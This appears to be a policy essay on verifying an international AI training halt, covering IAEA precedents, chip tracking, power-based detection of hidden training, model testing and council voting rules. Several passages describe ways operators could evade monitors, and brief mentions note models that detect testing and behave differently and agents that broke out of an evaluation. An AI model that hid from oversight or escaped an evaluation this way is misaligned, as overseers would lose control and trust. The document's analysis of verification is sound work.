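The strikes made it much harder for Iran to enrich uranium, but also much harder for anyone else to know what it has. Before the attacks, the IAEA knew the size of Iran's uranium stockpile in considerable detail and knew where Iran kept it. Afterwards, Iran had fewer working centrifuges, more reason to want a bomb, and uranium that nobody was counting. Iraq also started a more secretive programme after Israel attacked Osirak in 1981, although it might have done so anyway. An attack on a data centre could leave outsiders knowing even less about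 what remains, because the owners could copy a trained AI model before or even during the attack.

### Why the inspectors cannot get in

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi (2026), argues that access for inspectors is "materially impossible" while the attacks and threats continue. He points out that the IAEA withdrew its own inspectors for safety reasons, and that it has never reported the diversion of even a gram of material in Iran. He also appeals to the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on obligations that have become impossible to perform and on a fundamental change of circumstances. In his view, the attackers are responsible for Iran's inability to carry out its obligations, which it has not suspended.

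The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that only Iran is now preventing the inspectors from returning. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they cite the IAEA's repeated assurance that there is no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out, and they insist that a state cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances. The IAEA is somewhat gentler, calling the situation created by the attacks unprecedented and encouraging Iran to allow inspectors back through "technical and gradual measures", according to Arab News.

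Neither side has changed its position. Iran told the IAEA that inspections cannot resume until the United States lifts its military threat, according to a confidential report of 13 November 2026 described in JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). At the Board meeting that followed, the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi told the Board that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. According to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect.

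Iran is right that inspectors would be in danger. American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, the day before Grossi spoke to the Board, and the United States was one of the governments demanding access. But danger to inspectors does not explain why Iran has not sent a written report on its uranium. Fear of another attack might explain it, because Iran accuses the IAEA of helping the attackers, which Grossi denies. This fear does not give Iran a strong legal excuse. The rule on impossibility applies when something indispensable to carrying out the treaty has disappeared or been destroyed, and courts have made the rule on changed circumstances very hard to satisfy.

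A government will not willingly tell inspectors where its most valuable equipment is if it expects an enemy's air force to learn the location. It would have the same reason to hide its data centres. An AI treaty that relied on both inspections and the threat of air strikes would therefore need a credible promise that states that admit inspectors will not be attacked.

### How far the agency's defence holds

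Supporters of the IAEA often say that it detects violations well but that its members fail to act on them. North Korea is the best example. Inspectors exposed a false declaration within months, the Board quickly found North Korea in noncompliance, and the Security Council did almost nothing.

The defence of the IAEA is weaker elsewhere. It missed Iraq's programme for years while inspecting buildings on the same site. Exiles revealed Iran's Natanz plant. The IAEA did not know about Libya's secret enrichment programme until Libya gave it up in December 2003, after talks with the United States and Britain. In 2007, Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor. In most of these cases, somebody else found the hidden site and the IAEA then worked out what it meant. The IAEA is good at testing a state's story against physical evidence once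 it knows where to look. Its tools are stronger than they were in 1991, but it has not shown that it can reliably find a secret programme on its own.

Inspection has worked well where a state wanted to be believed. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed in 1993 that it had built six bombs and taken them apart. It opened its records and former weapons sites to the IAEA, which checked the history of its uranium and found no sign that it had kept a weapon. In Iraq, inspectors dismantled a programme against the government's will, but this followed a military defeat, and all the permanent members of the Security Council initially supported them. Inspectors also did their job in North Korea from 1994 to 2002 and in Iran under the 2015 deal, after each government had accepted limits in exchange for something it wanted.

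These successes are encouraging for an AI treaty that both the United States and China want to keep. But they offer little guidance on how an agency could hold either country to its promises against its will, because nobody could impose Iraq's terms on either one.

The delays are also long by the standards of AI. In the nine months between the first evidence and a formal finding on North Korea, a violator with 100,000 advanced chips could complete two training runs of 10^27 FLOP each. The table measures every interval from the first evidence that reached the IAEA or the public, not from the start of the secret work, which in Iraq had begun about nine years earlier.

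| Case | First evidence | Years to finding | Years to referral | Years to outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | June 1991, calutron parts on trucks | Less than 0.1 (July 1991) | Less than 0.1 (July 1991) | 2.7 (February 1994) | Inspectors remove the last known weapons-usable uranium |
| North Korea | Mid-1992, plutonium samples | About 0.8 (April 1993) | About 0.8 (April 1993) | About 14 (October 2006) | First nuclear test |
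| Iran, first referral | August 2002, Natanz and Arak revealed | 3.1 (September 2005) | 3.5 (February 2006) | 12.9 (July 2015) | Nuclear deal, which the United States leaves in 2018 |
| Iran, second referral | 2019, uranium particles at an undeclared site | About 6 (June 2025) | About 7.5 (September 2026) | About 6 (June 2025) | Strikes the day after the finding. The uranium is still unaccounted for in November 2026 |

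## The expertise and computing power the body would need

IAEA inspectors could work out from a few swabs when North Korea had separated its plutonium, because physicists had spent decades learning how such material behaves. An AI agency would have far less research to build on. As a verifier, it would have to find existing chips, track new ones, tell training apart from inference (running a finished model), and test models for dangerous abilities. Some of the methods are ready to use, but others have so far worked only on a single chip or in a simulation.

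### Finding existing chips

Owners would declare their large clusters, and the agency would check the declarations against sales records, electricity data, satellite images and interviews with people who build data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI, using public information, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but placed only 15% of the total in known facilities. Epoch was looking only for large, visible sites, so an agency with legal powers should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

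Analysts can recognise an AI data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs a large water-cooled plant, which is unusual for a building of that size. A site with 1,000 has coolers like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container. This estimate rests on one study, in which software searching satellite images found every facility above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but they don't publish their results.

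These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, because a converted smelter would already have the power lines. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records don't reliably show where those chips are now. For declared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends the IAEA practice of comparing the building with its design plans and looking for hidden rooms.

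An agency could find 99% of the world's chips and still fail, because the missing 1% would be about 200,000 chips, enough for a very large training cluster if they were all in one place.

### Tracking new chips

New chips would be easier to track, because they pass through so few factories. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make their high-bandwidth memory. Agency staff could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, since in the worst case governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

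MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, partly because many data centres do no AI training. The United States already has a practical reason to track chips because it restricts their export. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. An update to chips' built-in software could let them report their own location. This would help against smugglers, but owners can refuse the update, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand attack by a government.

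Tracking could fail if chips are stolen in transit or if a country builds a supply chain hidden from inspectors. China already makes some AI chips, so its cooperation matters here almost as much as TSMC's. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a secret factory for frontier chips is not currently feasible. It would become more feasible if dangerous models needed fewer or simpler chips, though the factory would still be easier to spot than the data centre it supplied.

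### Telling training from inference

Locating a chip does not show whether its owner is using it for training or for inference. One remedy is to slow the connections between chips, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model usually need to exchange much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as promising and harder to fake than other high-level measurements, but warns of numerous drawbacks. Researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections. Much of modern training also consists of having a model generate answers and then rewarding the good ones, and generating those answers is itself inference.

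Another approach is to measure the electricity that a chip uses. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The most recognisable part was the repeated updating of the model's numbers, which happens in training but not in inference.

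They then disguised the training in four ways. The improved detector caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises it had not encountered, but it did much worse on the fourth until they added a special rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. Such a probe has the advantage of belonging to the inspectors, whereas the chip's own power readings pass through software that the operator controls. But somebody has to install and guard the probes, which probably means keeping inspectors on site permanently.

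Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors first record the chip doing its permitted work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the first recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that it is failing, so the inspectors would have to control the machines while they record.

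One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip, but at a site with 100,000 separately monitored chips, the same rate would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The agency would have to look for patterns across many chips, which should be possible because a large training run uses thousands of them at once. However, both experiments used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Frontier models are thousands of times larger.

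A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm that caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, but only in simulated data. Disguise lowered the detection rate and made training more expensive. The detector also gave a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day for each meter, and other work with a similar rhythm can set it off.

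Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job and check that they get the same result. Chips that securely record their own work would be better, but Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that mechanisms able to resist a capable government were two to five years away. New chips with such mechanisms might then take another four years to spread, although refitting old ones could be quicker. The MIRI agreement's fallback, switching off chips that nobody can verify, is reliable, but lawful users would lose the use of their chips whenever the agency was unable to verify them.

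### Chips and uranium

Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while the IAEA has to measure powders, liquids and gases, and expects small discrepancies. But counting uranium works because a state that makes a bomb has to take the material from somewhere, whereas chips used for a forbidden training run are still in their racks afterward. The run produces a file that someone can copy, and leaves no physical residue on the chips that inspectors could swab for.

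There is also no number of chips that corresponds to the IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235. A small cluster can do the same arithmetic as a large one if it has long enough:

seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 5 × 10^14)

This assumes that an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a common 16-bit format and achieves half of that in practice. It also assumes that the chips run without stopping and have fast enough connections to work as one machine. Large clusters often achieve less than half their rated speed, which lengthens the times. Lower-precision arithmetic roughly halves the times, and the shorter times in MIRI's plan assume it.

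| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 14 days | 4 years | 4,000 years | None |
| 100 | 100 kW | 2.3 days | 230 days | 630 years | Fits in a container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 63 years | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 6.3 years | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it |
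| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 230 days | Difficult to hide |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices, is the most awkward case for the MIRI agreement. Satellites might not detect it, and it would exceed the agreement's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over three weeks. A site with 100,000 chips is easier to find but leaves almost no time to react. In the month or so between the IAEA's normal checks on highly enriched uranium, it could do 130 times the computation the limit allows.

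A violator could pass the limit without building superintelligence, because the limit contains a safety margin of unknown size. If superintelligence took 10^27 FLOP, a small hidden site would be no use to the violator, but if it took 10^25, a site with 100,000 chips would need a little over two days.

### Cheaper training and AI-run research

Any margin that exists today shrinks as training methods improve. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. Sixteen chips can do about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in a month, one-fiftieth of the 10^24 FLOP that the agreement bans. At the slow rate, an unmonitored cluster of that size could, in three and a half years, produce in a month what now takes 10^24 FLOP. At the fast rate, it could do so in eleven months.

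A halt would probably slow these improvements, because it would restrict research and stop the large experiments that some of it depends on. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the agency lowered its limits to keep up, the search for hidden chips would fail first. Chips already being monitored would stay monitored however low the limit went, but smaller sites are harder to find, and far more buildings could contain them.

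AI systems that do AI research would make this worse. The MIRI agreement relies on tracking a fairly small number of human experts, and Barnett, who worked on it, points out that this would be far less effective if AI systems could do the experts' work. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, and the 16 H100s that the agreement leaves unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so one unmonitored cluster could just about run such a model. It would be slow compared with a large data centre, but there could be many such clusters.

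Once a model could design dangerous successors, the agency would have to monitor even small clusters. Ordering the owner to delete the model would not help much, since nobody can prove to a rival government that no copies remain. Barnett concludes that governments should stop anyone from training such a model, so the agency would need to recognise the danger early, partly by testing models.

### Testing models

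Testers give a model tasks such as breaking into a mock computer network or planning a laboratory procedure, and compare the results with what experts can do. They also try to get past its refusals. The British and American institutes already do this work routinely, and it is more mature than most of the hardware checks. Tests can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt to find one is weak evidence that the model is safe. The testers may not have found the right instructions, or the model may need only a little more training. Some models also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

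The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes test results, safety measures and a system's uses among the claims that might need to be verified. To verify test results, the agency would also have to establish that it was testing the right model, because a developer could hand over a weaker version or retrain the model after the test. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights with that of the version running in the data centre, but only if the owner gave them access to both.

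An agency could do some of this without its own computers by sending questions to a model on the developer's machines. This costs little, and the weights stay where they are. However, the developer could see the tests or answer with a different model, and either the developer or its government could withdraw access. To produce results that a rival state would believe, the agency needs machines it controls, either at its own site or in a locked room at the developer's. These machines would also have to be securely cut off from outside networks, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident broke out of an evaluation.

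Checking training runs need not take much hardware under a strict limit on training compute. Rerunning 1% of a 10^24 FLOP training run takes 10^22 FLOP, or two weeks on 16 chips. With a few hundred chips, the agency could test models and check several such runs at once. If the rules instead allowed runs of 10^27 FLOP, rerunning 1% of one would occupy 10,000 chips for more than three weeks, and those chips would cost about $300 million. A ban on frontier training would be much cheaper to check than a system that permits it under supervision.

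### Staff, money and pay

The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and roughly two-fifths of it goes to safeguards. The agency has about 2,500 staff, including around 300 inspectors. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, which is too many to station inspectors permanently at each one. The inspectors therefore depend on over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Seals work well on a container of uranium that nobody needs to open, but they would do little to show what a working chip was calculating.

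An AI agency would need more people per site than the IAEA, at least until remote monitoring improves. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people. Having two inspectors at every site at all times would therefore take between 3,400 and 13,000 inspectors, more than ten times as many as the IAEA has. At $200,000 each, including travel and support, they would cost between $0.7 billion and $2.7 billion a year.

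The UK AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Four teams of that size, for testing models and following research, would add around $350 million a year. With data centre inspectors included, the total comes to roughly $1 billion to $3 billion a year. This may be too high, because many data centres hold no AI chips and moving chips into fewer sites would reduce the number of inspectors, or too low, because companies have built a great deal since 2023. The sum is large for an international agency, but even $3 billion is only about half of one per cent of the more than $600 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026, mostly in data centres.

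Finding the right people would be harder than finding the money. Most inspectors could be electricians, network engineers and former data-centre managers rather than AI researchers, and an agency could pay them competitively. But it would also need perhaps a few hundred people who understand frontier training well enough to judge a new method or notice that something is missing from a declaration. The leading American laboratories advertise salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000 for such people, and shares can be worth more than the salary. The British institute has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, and senior specialists in the UN system earn broadly similar amounts.

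The British institute has nevertheless hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some people will accept much lower pay for work they think is important. It is uncertain whether several hundred would. The simplest solution is to exempt the agency from the UN pay scale. Five hundred experts at $500,000 each would cost $250 million a year, which is affordable within a budget of this size.

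A halt would also make experts easier to recruit. The leading companies would no longer need thousands of people to build larger models, and many of those people would be looking for work. Governments would have a security reason to employ them as well. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills elsewhere. An AI agency could do something similar and would gain useful staff. However, it would have to recruit the first inspectors before the halt, while the laboratories were still competing for them.

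### What a sole developer would need

A sole developer would need most of this and a frontier laboratory as well. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is about $3.5 billion, so one such site would cost around 15 years of that budget. CERN receives even less in yearly contributions. The European Union's budget of nearly €200 billion a year could pay for several sites, but the EU is a union of states with its own revenue and parliament, and it spends most of the money on farms and poorer regions.

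The project's needs would depend on whether everyone else had stopped building frontier models. If companies continued, an international laboratory would have to keep up with their spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Under an effective ban, it could start more modestly. MAGIC, for example, would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Training one on 10,000 H100s would take about 46 days, and the chips would cost around $300 million, well within what CERN's members contribute each year. An international body could therefore afford safety research on models of that size, but it could race the largest companies only if its members funded it as a military priority.

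The body also would not need to own the chips. At typical 2025 prices of $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, renting 100,000 of them for a year would cost about $2 billion. Renting would be a convenient way to start, but the data centre's owner would need to give the project exclusive and secure use of it. The rent would cover only the hardware, and the body would still need to know how to run a frontier training project. That knowledge is held largely by people who work at a few companies.

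### Taking over existing laboratories

Governments could therefore use the laboratories that already exist. An international body has no power to seize a company, so each state would have to take over the laboratories on its own territory and hand them to the project. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take AI chips under its constitutional power to acquire private property for public use, provided it pays fair compensation. It would probably need a law first, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

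Compensating the owners of whole companies would be expensive, because investors value the leading American developers at hundreds of billions of dollars each. Taking only the chips and data centres would be cheaper. The MIRI agreement does not require owners to give up even those, although Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy out owners who would rather sell.

If a government seized an AI company, employees who objected could resign or work badly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. A ban on competitors would give employees of a seized company fewer places to go, and some might welcome an end to the race, but the project would still have to persuade the best of them to stay.

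Under pooling, the gentler option, companies would second researchers to the joint project, lease it computing power and license their methods in return for payment and a share of later profits. This would keep working teams together and avoid years of construction. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

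Pooling expertise and computing power would be much harder between countries than within one. American and Chinese laboratories would have to show each other training methods that both governments regard as strategic secrets, and either side could keep what it learned if the project failed. They could begin by pooling safety research and some computing time without sharing their best models. But then the international body would be one more laboratory alongside the two countries' own frontier programmes.

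## How the body would decide, and how fast

An international body with skilled inspectors and plenty of chips would still need a way to turn their reports into decisions. It would have to:

- declare that a state or company has broken the rules
- order someone to stop a training run or shut down a data centre
- change a threshold, for example by lowering the training limit as methods improve
- declare that the danger is over and the halt can end

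Some mistakes in these decisions would do far more harm than others. The body can reverse an unnecessary shutdown the next morning. If it ignores a real violation or ends a halt too early, someone may build a superintelligence that nobody can control, and no later vote would help. It therefore makes sense to let a few members start a temporary shutdown but require many to end a halt.

Ending the halt is the hardest decision because researchers have not agreed on any measurement that would show that superintelligence is safe to build. Checking a training run is easier because inspectors can compare it with a FLOP limit.

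### How existing bodies vote

Each of the 35 members of the IAEA's Board of Governors has one vote. Under the Agency's Statute, the budget and a few other matters need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and everything else needs a simple majority. Abstentions don't count, so the June 2025 finding against Iran, which only three members opposed, needed just four votes to pass. Iran's case was delayed for years mostly because governments did not want to hold a vote.

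CERN's convention also gives each member state one vote, whatever it pays. Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget and has one vote out of 25. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds. Large contributors can accept this partly because the worst result of losing a vote is a physics programme they would not have chosen.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, weighted votes by investment. Under its 1973 agreement, an important decision passed if either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted vote supported it, or all but three of the governors did, whatever their shares. This gave the largest investor a lot of influence without a veto. A member with 40% of the vote could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second.

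The UN Security Council has 15 members, and Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes for any substantive decision, with no permanent member voting against. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against itself or an ally. When the five permanent members agree, the Council can act quickly. In August 1990, it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day the invasion began and imposed sanctions four days later.

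The most useful rule for an AI treaty to copy is in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one member state demand a challenge inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all members of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, so if both states sit on the Council, the inspection proceeds when any nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it. To act on what the inspectors find, however, the Council normally needs a two-thirds majority of all its members.

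No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, which would carry out such inspections. Its members have asked for ad hoc missions instead, in Syria and elsewhere. They are probably reluctant to request challenge inspections because an accuser has to reveal some of its evidence and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

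Practical obstacles could also delay an inspection. By the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and fewer than half had made arrangements to clear the inspectors' aircraft. The rule shows that the United States, Russia and China will sign a treaty that makes inspection the default, but not what they would do when inspectors landed. An AI treaty could at least let the agency's own staff request inspections, so that no government has to make the accusation.

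### The rules in the AI proposals

The agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China, the initial members of its Executive Council, a veto over nearly everything. The council needs consensus to find a violation or approve a challenge inspection, and either member can overrule the technical body. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the chemical weapons rule but drop its most important feature, which is that the accused state cannot vote. If Washington suspected a secret data centre in China, the inspection could not go ahead unless Beijing approved it. China would then have 24 hours to open the site to inspectors whom both governments had accepted.

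The same two governments also have to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP. The veto makes the system safer there, because nobody trains the model if the governments disagree. But a disagreement about an inspection keeps inspectors out of the building. Because a veto leaves the default in place, the drafters of a treaty need to choose that default carefully.

Scher and colleagues keep the council small because they think it can respond faster if fewer members have to agree.

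The book's draft treaty removes the veto, as Baruch's plan did in 1946. Under *Article III*, every member of the International Superintelligence Agency has one vote in a general conference, which sets policy, approves the budget and elects ten of the 15 members of an Executive Council. The five permanent members of the Security Council hold the remaining seats. The Executive Council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then decides by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could send inspectors into the United States or China. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General, who runs the agency's staff, takes a two-thirds majority.

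The multi-sovereign deterrence proposal would concentrate most frontier computing in a few supervised sites under a body modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which six states founded in the early 1950s. The Community's nine-member High Authority could give coal and steel companies binding orders by majority vote. Its members were barred from taking instructions from governments, but some measures needed the consent of a council of ministers, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority. The AI version would also let a large minority of member states, perhaps 30%, impose a pause even if the central body objected, while the heaviest penalties would need broad support.

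The High Authority could not always act independently in a crisis. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, it asked the ministers for permission to declare a "manifest crisis" and set production quotas, and they refused. The 30% rule would avoid that problem for pauses, because the central body could not block them and they would not need the agreement of most governments.

### What a veto costs

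Suppose a violation is real and each veto holder independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to act. The chance that all *n* veto holders agree is 0.8^*n*, which is 64% for two and 33% for five. If all 15 members of a council had a veto, the chance would be under 4%.

Making action the default reverses this. If the body acts unless every member votes to stop it, the chance of action is 1 − 0.2^*n*, which is 96% for two members and 99.97% for five. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose there is no violation, but each member would still want to act with a chance of 0.1, by mistake or out of hostility:

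| Rule | Members | Chance of acting on a real violation | Chance of acting on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member must agree to act | 2 | 64% | 1% |
| Every member must agree to act | 5 | 33% | 0.001% |
| The body acts unless every member agrees to stop | 2 | 96% | 19% |
| The body acts unless every member agrees to stop | 5 | 99.97% | 41% |
| A majority must agree to act | 15 | 99.6% | 0.003% |
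| At least 30% must agree to act | 20 | Over 99.99% | 1.1% |

False alarms matter more if most suspicions are wrong. If the body received 100 reports of suspicious activity a year and two were correct, five veto holders would on average act on fewer than one of the correct reports and almost never on a false one. If action were the default, they would act on both correct reports and about 40 false ones.

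An agency could tolerate 40 unnecessary inspections a year, but 40 unnecessary shutdowns would be harder to justify. Shutting down 100,000 H100s for a week costs around $40 million at 2025 rental prices, and more if a hospital or a bank depends on them. Forty unnecessary air strikes would be a disaster. Action by default therefore suits inspections and short pauses, but not irreversible measures.

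By these figures, an ordinary majority looks better than either a veto or action by default, but this assumes that members vote independently, and governments vote with their allies. If eight of the 15 members were close to the accused state, a majority might never act. Under the 30% rule, six allied governments out of 20 could shut down a rival's project whenever they liked.

Independence also fails for a government accused of cheating, which will almost certainly not vote for action against itself. If it has a veto, the chance of action falls to nearly zero whatever the others think. The Chemical Weapons Convention solves this by excluding the accused from the vote. That would not work in a council of two, because the accuser would decide alone. A council that excluded the accused would need enough other members for both Washington and Beijing to trust the result.

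### Decision time and breakout time

A decision is useful only if it comes before the violator finishes. A site with 100,000 chips would need less than six hours to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in both treaty drafts, and would do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a full day. No council of governments can reliably decide within six hours.

The International Superintelligence Agency allows 24 hours for consensus before it can vote, by which time the violator would therefore have done about four times the permitted training. Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing to enter a site. With 12 hours' notice, that makes five days, enough time to do over 20 times the permitted training. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser waits for the explanation and the council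 then approves an inspection immediately, inspectors could be inside after six days, by which time the violator might have done 26 times the permitted training.

Any of these procedures would be fast enough if superintelligence took 10^27 FLOP. If it took 10^25 FLOP, which such a site could do in about two days, only the 24-hour vote would come in time. Permanent inspectors would notice many violations at declared sites sooner, so the delays matter most for hidden sites.

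Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling before they attack a suspected site. A slow council could therefore cause unnecessary attacks as well as missed violations.

### Automatic triggers and emergency powers

Governments can save time by agreeing in advance how they will respond to a given event. Stock exchanges already do this. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, American exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes without anyone voting on it. This happened four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule with a lower threshold in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. Investors seem to have made the falls worse by rushing to sell before the cut-off.

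An AI treaty could use triggers that leave little room for argument. Chips could pause if a monitoring device stopped reporting. Exports of new chips to a country could stop if it kept inspectors waiting for more than 24 hours, a delay that everyone could see.

Suspicious electricity use would be a much worse trigger. The building-level detector that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated has a 1% false-alarm rate, so it would wrongly shut down each site about three times a day. Requiring two independent detectors to agree would reduce this to one false shutdown per site every 35 days, or about 14 a day across 500 sites. Requiring three would reduce it to about one a week across all 500, though the real rate would be higher because an unusual but lawful job could set off all three at once. A violator who knew the threshold could also stay just below it. It would be better to send an inspector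 in response to these signals than to shut down the site.

Delegating decisions to a technical director is more flexible. Both treaty drafts let the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the maximum size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. After 30 days, the change needs the council's approval to continue. In the book's draft, a majority of the 15 members can keep it. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can end it. If each council member independently has an 80% chance of supporting a justified change, the council would approve it 99.6% of the time under the first rule and 64% under the second.

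Thirty days is a reasonable compromise because it gives governments time to think without leaving the world unprotected. The drafters should still allow the director only to tighten the rules, since a director who could loosen them for a month could permit a training run with irreversible results.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for making lasting changes without unanimity. Its members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind all members, including those that voted against them. In practice the members have decided by consensus, perhaps partly because they know a vote is possible.

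### Deciding that the halt can end

Existing treaties offer little help with ending a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the agreement altogether. They mostly cover what happens if a member wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

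Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing an AI halt. A fixed end date is easy to check but unrelated to the danger. Counting AI incidents is also fairly easy, but a quiet period with today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones. Anyone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents on purpose. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the most accurate condition, but Finke calls how to judge it "an open problem". Companies would work hard to pass whatever test the treaty set, whether or not their systems were safe.

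Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A body that had lifted a halt after the first result would have been wrong. The experiment tested for misuse by people, which is easier to check than whether a superintelligence would turn against them.

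Researchers have suggested stricter tests, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot cause certain harms or identifying all the concepts inside a model that together explain its output. Neither is possible for frontier models today, and Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as out of reach.

Governments could instead appoint a panel of experts and ask it, for example, whether ending the halt would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. But a government might care more than the panel about unemployment, or be willing to take greater risks, so it would hesitate to agree in advance to accept the panel's answer.

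Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would then need the member states' approval. If the states could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. The advantage is that researchers could study the problem before governments committed to an answer.

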